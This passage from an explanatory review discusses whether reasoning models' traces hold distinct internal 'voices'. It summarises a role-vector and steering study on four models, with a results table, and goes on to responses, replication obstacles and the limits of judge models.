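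The closest published experiment tracks roles instead of personality traits. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used instructions such as "Respond like a strategic planner" to make vectors for eight roles (interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter). They measured how strongly each vector was active as four models worked on MMLU-Pro questions. They don't cite the society-of-thought study, and they say their term "polylogue" doesn't imply separate agents or voices.

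For each paragraph of a trace, another language model chose the role that best described the text. Herrmann and colleagues ranked the eight vectors from most to least active and scored the paragraph as 1 divided by the rank of the chosen role. A paragraph labeled "planner" scored 1 if the planner vector was the most active and 0.5 if it came second. Random rankings would average 0.34. A tougher baseline was to always rank the roles by how common they were overall. The table gives these scores and the results of a steering experiment.

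| Model | Ranking by how common roles are | Ranking by internal activity | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

Internal activity exceeded the tougher comparison in only two models, and by small margins. The instruction-tuned model, the first in the table, wrote almost no exploratory paragraphs in the middle of its traces, yet its explorer vector stayed active. Either the model was exploring without writing about it or the vector doesn't specifically represent exploration.

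The roles weren't very distinct inside the models either. Eight independent vectors of equal weight would have an effective rank of 8, but the values ranged from 1.85 to 3.74. The solver and verifier vectors were one of the most similar pairs. This is some evidence against the idea that a trace's calculator and its critic are separate characters, though Herrmann and colleagues caution that using one prompt template for all the roles may have made the vectors more alike.

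Role activity helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but it did not clearly outperform activity along random directions. In the distilled DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a monitor vector still active at the end. Failure to solve the problem may have caused the continued monitoring, rather than the reverse, and the same may be true of the association between conflict and wrong answers in the society-of-thought data.

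In the steering experiment, Herrmann and colleagues strengthened or weakened roles at the points in a trace where those roles' activity had best predicted correct answers. Out of 504 questions per model, three models answered about 4, 11 and 22 more correctly with steering, while Phi-4-reasoning answered about 73 fewer correctly. The researchers report no significance tests. They also compared steering only with no steering, so random vectors might have done as well. The experiment gives the distinct-reasoner reading little support, but it doesn't refute that reading, because the eight roles were chosen in advance and may not match the voices in a particular trace.

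### Responses and replications

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares two authors with the society-of-thought study, makes stronger claims than the study did. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' accuracy advantage on hard tasks. The experiments they cite used small models, and the study's correlational estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B leaves most of the advantage unexplained. They acknowledge that the exact nature of the behaviour is still "to be further discovered".

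Other researchers have used the idea without testing it. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026), for example, cites societies of thought as background for experiments in which several models discuss what to ask.

No published study appears to have repeated the voice counts or diversity scores on newer models. One obstacle is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release their models' raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine. Summaries would be a poor substitute, because rewriting a trace can remove the hesitations and corrections that the judge treats as signs of a voice. But researchers could use recent open models such as Kimi-K2.6, whose steps Zhao and colleagues scored.

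Recent work on judge models suggests that a replication should include human readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a panel of judge models to compare stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. The panel chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people chose it 55.2% of the time. The panel's preference was partly associated with surface style. Rating stories differs from describing voices, but the society-of-thought study also uses a judge model to compare reasoning models with others, and the two kinds of model write in very different styles.

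The smallest differences in the voices' personality scores may also be unreliable. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes judge models' numerical scores as unreliable for fine distinctions and uses its judge only to sort text into three broad classes.

A replication could also give the judge transcripts of individual people thinking aloud as they solve problems. The human debates showed that the judge can find several speakers when several are present. If it also found a planner and a disagreeable critic in one person's transcript, the voices it reports would be a way of describing self-correction, whether a person or a model produced the text.
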